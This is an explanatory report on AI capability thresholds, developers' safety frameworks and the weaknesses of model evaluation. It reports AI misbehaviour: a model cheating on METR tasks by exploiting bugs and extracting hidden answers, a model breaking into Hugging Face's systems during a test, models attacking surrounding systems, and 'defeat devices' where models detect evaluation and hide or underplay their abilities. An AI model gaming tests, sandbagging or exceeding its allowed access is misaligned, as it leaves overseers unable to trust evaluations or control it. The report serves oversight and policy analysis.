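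## Capability thresholds set by AI developers

Governments worry about what an AI model can do, and training compute and company revenue are only indirect indicators of that. The largest AI developers try to measure it directly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

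A carmaker can tune an engine to an emissions limit but can't choose the limit, whereas an AI developer usually writes its own capability threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can revise the rule afterwards. Without anything as elaborate as Volkswagen's software, a developer that wanted to avoid a duty could test less thoroughly, interpret the threshold in its own favour or change what happens when a model crosses it.

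### Who writes the limit and who applies it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development.

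The thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Meaningful help has no unit of measurement, unlike a car's nitrogen oxide emissions, where 81 milligrams is over a limit of 80.

OpenAI does use numbers at an earlier stage, deciding in advance what score on its automated tests would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can declare the threshold crossed or not crossed, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its decision. It then makes recommendations to OpenAI's top management, which can reject them,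 and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

This resembles a company applying a broad accounting principle to its own lease. In the accounting experiments, principles seemed to restrain executives who expected to justify their decisions to an auditor, a regulator or a court, but most of the people who have to be convinced under OpenAI's framework work for OpenAI.

OpenAI can also change which dangers it tracks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it stopped tracking persuasion because it judged that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category. A company should revise its rules as it learns about a new technology, and OpenAI published its reasons. But outsiders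 may find it hard to tell whether a company revised its rules because it learned something or because the change was convenient.

In the online forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic argued that OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity was vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. The High threshold requires a model to automate attacks or the discovery of security flaws, and the critic worried that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automated anything.

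Even a well-worded capability threshold measures only a proxy for risk. Raman and colleagues point out that risk also depends on who can use the model and what protections surround it. Some researchers would prefer to set thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm, but for a rare catastrophe these estimates are so uncertain that they would probably give a wide range rather than a single cutoff.

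### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, shows how one of these thresholds works. Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

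The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had performed so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. A few weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both events. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold,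 but some work on Astra continued under stricter controls.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a browser and an operating system, both well protected. It found new flaws in both and built working attacks from them.

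This evidence did not automatically meet the threshold's wording. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. A company trying to avoid the Critical classification could have argued that two is not many, but OpenAI concluded from the evidence as a whole that Astra had reached the threshold and named it the company's first Critical model.

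In the same document, OpenAI judged that its safeguards were good enough for release. It reported that when testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated test where a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, and added monitoring that can stop a task.

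The framework called for OpenAI to specify the safeguards before resuming work. OpenAI's published record was less orderly. On 18 August, it was still planning to revise the framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. Two weeks later, it judged Astra by the 2025 wording, and explained what Critical safeguards had to cover in the same post that declared Astra's sufficient. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it formally classified Astra as Critical.

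OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had acted before it was sure, and had kept the riskiest work on hold until its new controls were ready. The delay was also burdensome. But the duty to halt was less demanding in practice than on paper. Astra's crossing of the threshold led to several weeks of delay, restricted access and extra monitoring. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work.

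### One model, three time horizons

OpenAI had to judge what Astra's results meant, but the results also depend on the evaluator's choices. The clearest example comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and is best known for its 50 per cent time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks, which take skilled people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

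In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running the model. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

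| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. To see how this can happen, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if those attempts are left out, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The first rate puts the model's time horizon below eight hours, and the other two put it above. METR has few very long tasks, so rescoring some of them can change the estimate a lot.

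No method of scoring attempts in which a model cheats is obviously correct. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. Breaking into the hidden parts of a test is also a skill that matters in cybersecurity, even if it is not the skill the task was meant to measure.

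If a law had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been under it by METR's usual method and over it by the other two, without anyone falsifying results. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, which requires a model to fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it, so its judgement was not wholly independent of the company's. The threshold is also hard to test in time. One of its two indicators is a major improvement in OpenAI's models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which nobody could confirm until those months had passed.

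### Do developers stay just below their thresholds?

OpenAI has treated several of its models as having crossed a threshold. If it behaved like the carmakers near a Gas Guzzler step, it would report models that stopped just short. It rated ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, High for biological risk in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Because its models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, it began to plan as though every new model could be High in cybersecurity. It first treated a model as High in that category in February 2026. It applied both classifications as a precaution, without firm proof that the models had reached that level.

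A developer may treat a capability threshold as crossed as a precaution. To avoid this, it needs evidence that the model isn't dangerous, rather than the usual evidence that it is, and a borderline result counts against the company.

OpenAI may have had practical reasons to be candid. The framework notes that a company can reuse many safeguards, so most of the cost falls on the first model to cross a threshold. Keeping the next model below it then saves little, as is true for a developer that already has several models above the compute threshold. By declaring a crossing, a company also tells customers that its model is unusually capable, whereas admitting to nitrogen oxide emissions would not have helped carmakers sell diesels. And a developer that overlooked a dangerous ability would be in serious trouble if someone later used it. These are guesses about motives, but they suggest that the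 incentive to stay just below a threshold is weaker for AI models than for cars.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September 2026, reports that the model reached one weapons threshold but not a higher one. An honest developer would report this about a model whose ability lay between the two, but so would a developer that accepted the duties of the lower threshold and wanted to avoid those of the higher one. Outsiders can't count how many models are just below a threshold, because the thresholds are defined in words and there are few models. Known crossings are good evidence that developers do not always avoid thresholds, but they can't show how often a developer has stretched its judgement to stay below one.

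Developers can change the duties their thresholds trigger, which is the stronger reason for concern. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

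OpenAI has reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

There is a sensible argument for the clause, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model. The conditions also make the clause hard to use. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. But if every developer adopted such a clause, the industry's safeguards could settle just above those of its least careful member.

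Volkswagen could not change the penalty for failing the emissions test, so it falsified the result. An AI developer that controls both the test and the consequences can report its results honestly and then weaken the consequences. A search for models bunched below a threshold would not detect this.

Developers have also slowed down when no threshold required it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and promised not to use a new frontier model for research on future models during its first 14 days, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Both companies chose delays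 they could have avoided, which counts in their favour, but they also decided for themselves how long to wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

### Under-testing, and models that recognise a test

A developer can miss a model's dangerous ability by testing for it poorly. Evaluators might give the model too little time or poor tools, or test a version trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses every hacking task scores zero, but someone who gets around the refusals may still be able to use it for hacking. Under-testing takes little effort, requires no deception by the model, and is hard to distinguish from an ordinary shortage of time.

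OpenAI's framework tries to prevent under-testing with rules on elicitation. Testers are supposed to use the model's most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI also treats any single result as a lower bound, because people will find better ways to use the model after its release. A developer that follows these rules has much less room to under-test, but outsiders mostly have to trust that it follows them.

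Alternatively, the model itself may behave differently when someone tests it. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, a paper that has not been through peer review, defines this by analogy with the emissions cases. An AI system contains a defeat device if it has all of the following:

- something that detects whether the system is under evaluation
- a concealed change in behaviour when it detects one
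- a gap between the results in evaluation and in normal use, in the direction that helps it pass

The definition excludes a model that openly refuses a dangerous request, because it conceals nothing, and a model that does worse on unfamiliar questions, because it has not detected a test. Ferrara distinguishes what a test nominally requires from its purpose. If developers may release a model only when it scores low on a test of dangerous ability, a model can meet that requirement by deliberately doing badly, which defeats the test's purpose.

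An engineer may install a defeat device, as happened at Volkswagen, or one may emerge from training without anyone intending it. Researchers have observed models behaving differently when they appear to be under evaluation. The emergent kind is hard to fit into emissions law, because Cockerill's definition in the English diesel case depended on a device's purpose, and behaviour that no engineer wrote may have no purpose in that sense. Ferrara avoids this problem by defining a defeat device entirely by what the system does. That makes it possible to test for one, but leaves open who should be responsible when nobody installed it.

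Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) had drawn the comparison with Volkswagen a year earlier in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They noted that people were responsible for most past cases of machines that misled a test, such as smartphones with software that boosted performance during common benchmarks. But they also described a biology simulation in which researchers tried to stop digital organisms from reproducing quickly by checking their reproduction rates at set times. Without any planning, the organisms evolved to reproduce quickly except during the checks, because the checks removed those that were reproducing quickly when tested.

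Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why this matters. A company is unsure whether its programming assistant is safe, and puts the chance that it is untrustworthy at 50 per cent. An untrustworthy assistant would write deliberately insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing wrong. The probability that an untrustworthy assistant would pass them all is:

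0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

The chance that the assistant is untrustworthy therefore falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But the calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. If an untrustworthy assistant could always recognise a test and behaved well only then, it would pass all 1,000, just as a trustworthy one would, and the chance would still be 50 per cent, even after 100,000 tests. More testing can make up for a developer's half-hearted effort, but judging a model that recognises tests requires a different kind of evidence.

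METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. It might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought ordinary testing before release could not settle whether they had, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Which checks are in force

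The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, addresses both problems. Developers that sign it agree to use elicitation methods strong enough to minimise the risk of underestimating a model, including the risk that the model misleads its evaluators. Their elicitation must also match what people trying to misuse the model could realistically achieve. Developers must leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

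For example, a developer might believe that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 per cent on a certain test. If its testing could plausibly understate a score by 15 percentage points, it would apply the stronger safeguards to any model that scored 45 per cent or more. Raman and colleagues had recommended margins of this kind. Developers could still aim for just under 45 per cent, but a model with that score would probably be below the danger point even if the tests had understated its score.

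Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The duties behind the code are binding and in force, and the European Commission can fine developers who break them. Developers have begun to write documents to show that they comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" and lists the Commission among the bodies whose feedback may inform its assessments.

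California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, regulates what developers say about their own rules. A large developer that makes an important change to its published plan for catastrophic risks must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about compliance with the plan, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

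This makes it riskier for a company to claim that a model is below a threshold when its own tests suggest otherwise. It does much less about a developer that tests too little and honestly reports a low score, and it lets developers loosen their plans as long as they do so publicly. The penalty is also small for a company with billions in revenue, though a lawsuit would do other damage. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, takes a similar approach.

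California does not require independent audits, but developers must explain how they use outside assessors. A bill the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required an independent audit every year.

Outside evaluators already test some models, but mostly on the developer's terms. In its framework, OpenAI promises outside tests only when it thinks a model warrants them and suitable testers are available. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It still warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

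An evaluator working inside the company could see much more. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Both commitments are voluntary. Their value will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their findings without permission and on who pays them. The way testers were paid was a weakness of Europe's old car tests.

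The US government has offered advice on cheating by models, the problem that spoiled METR's measurement. Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the centre's old test records for examples. On one internal cybersecurity test, at least 4.8 per cent of the records showed models succeeding by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On two other tests, one of cybersecurity and one of programming, the shares were 0.3 per cent or less for each type of cheating. They suggest that evaluators read through the records of each test, close loopholes, state clearly what a model may do, and agree on common rules for each benchmark. Common rules would stop two evaluators from reporting 11 and 270 hours for the same model. The suggestions are preliminary and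 voluntary.

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal would go further by giving all developers the same thresholds and the same measure of ability. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before going past each threshold. The main measure, used with other tests, would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. A shared number would be harder to reinterpret than "meaningful" help, and no developer could revise it alone.

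Later improvements can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity much, a weakness Heim and Koessler also found in training compute. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, says OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI published its models' scores to encourage others to do the same, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.
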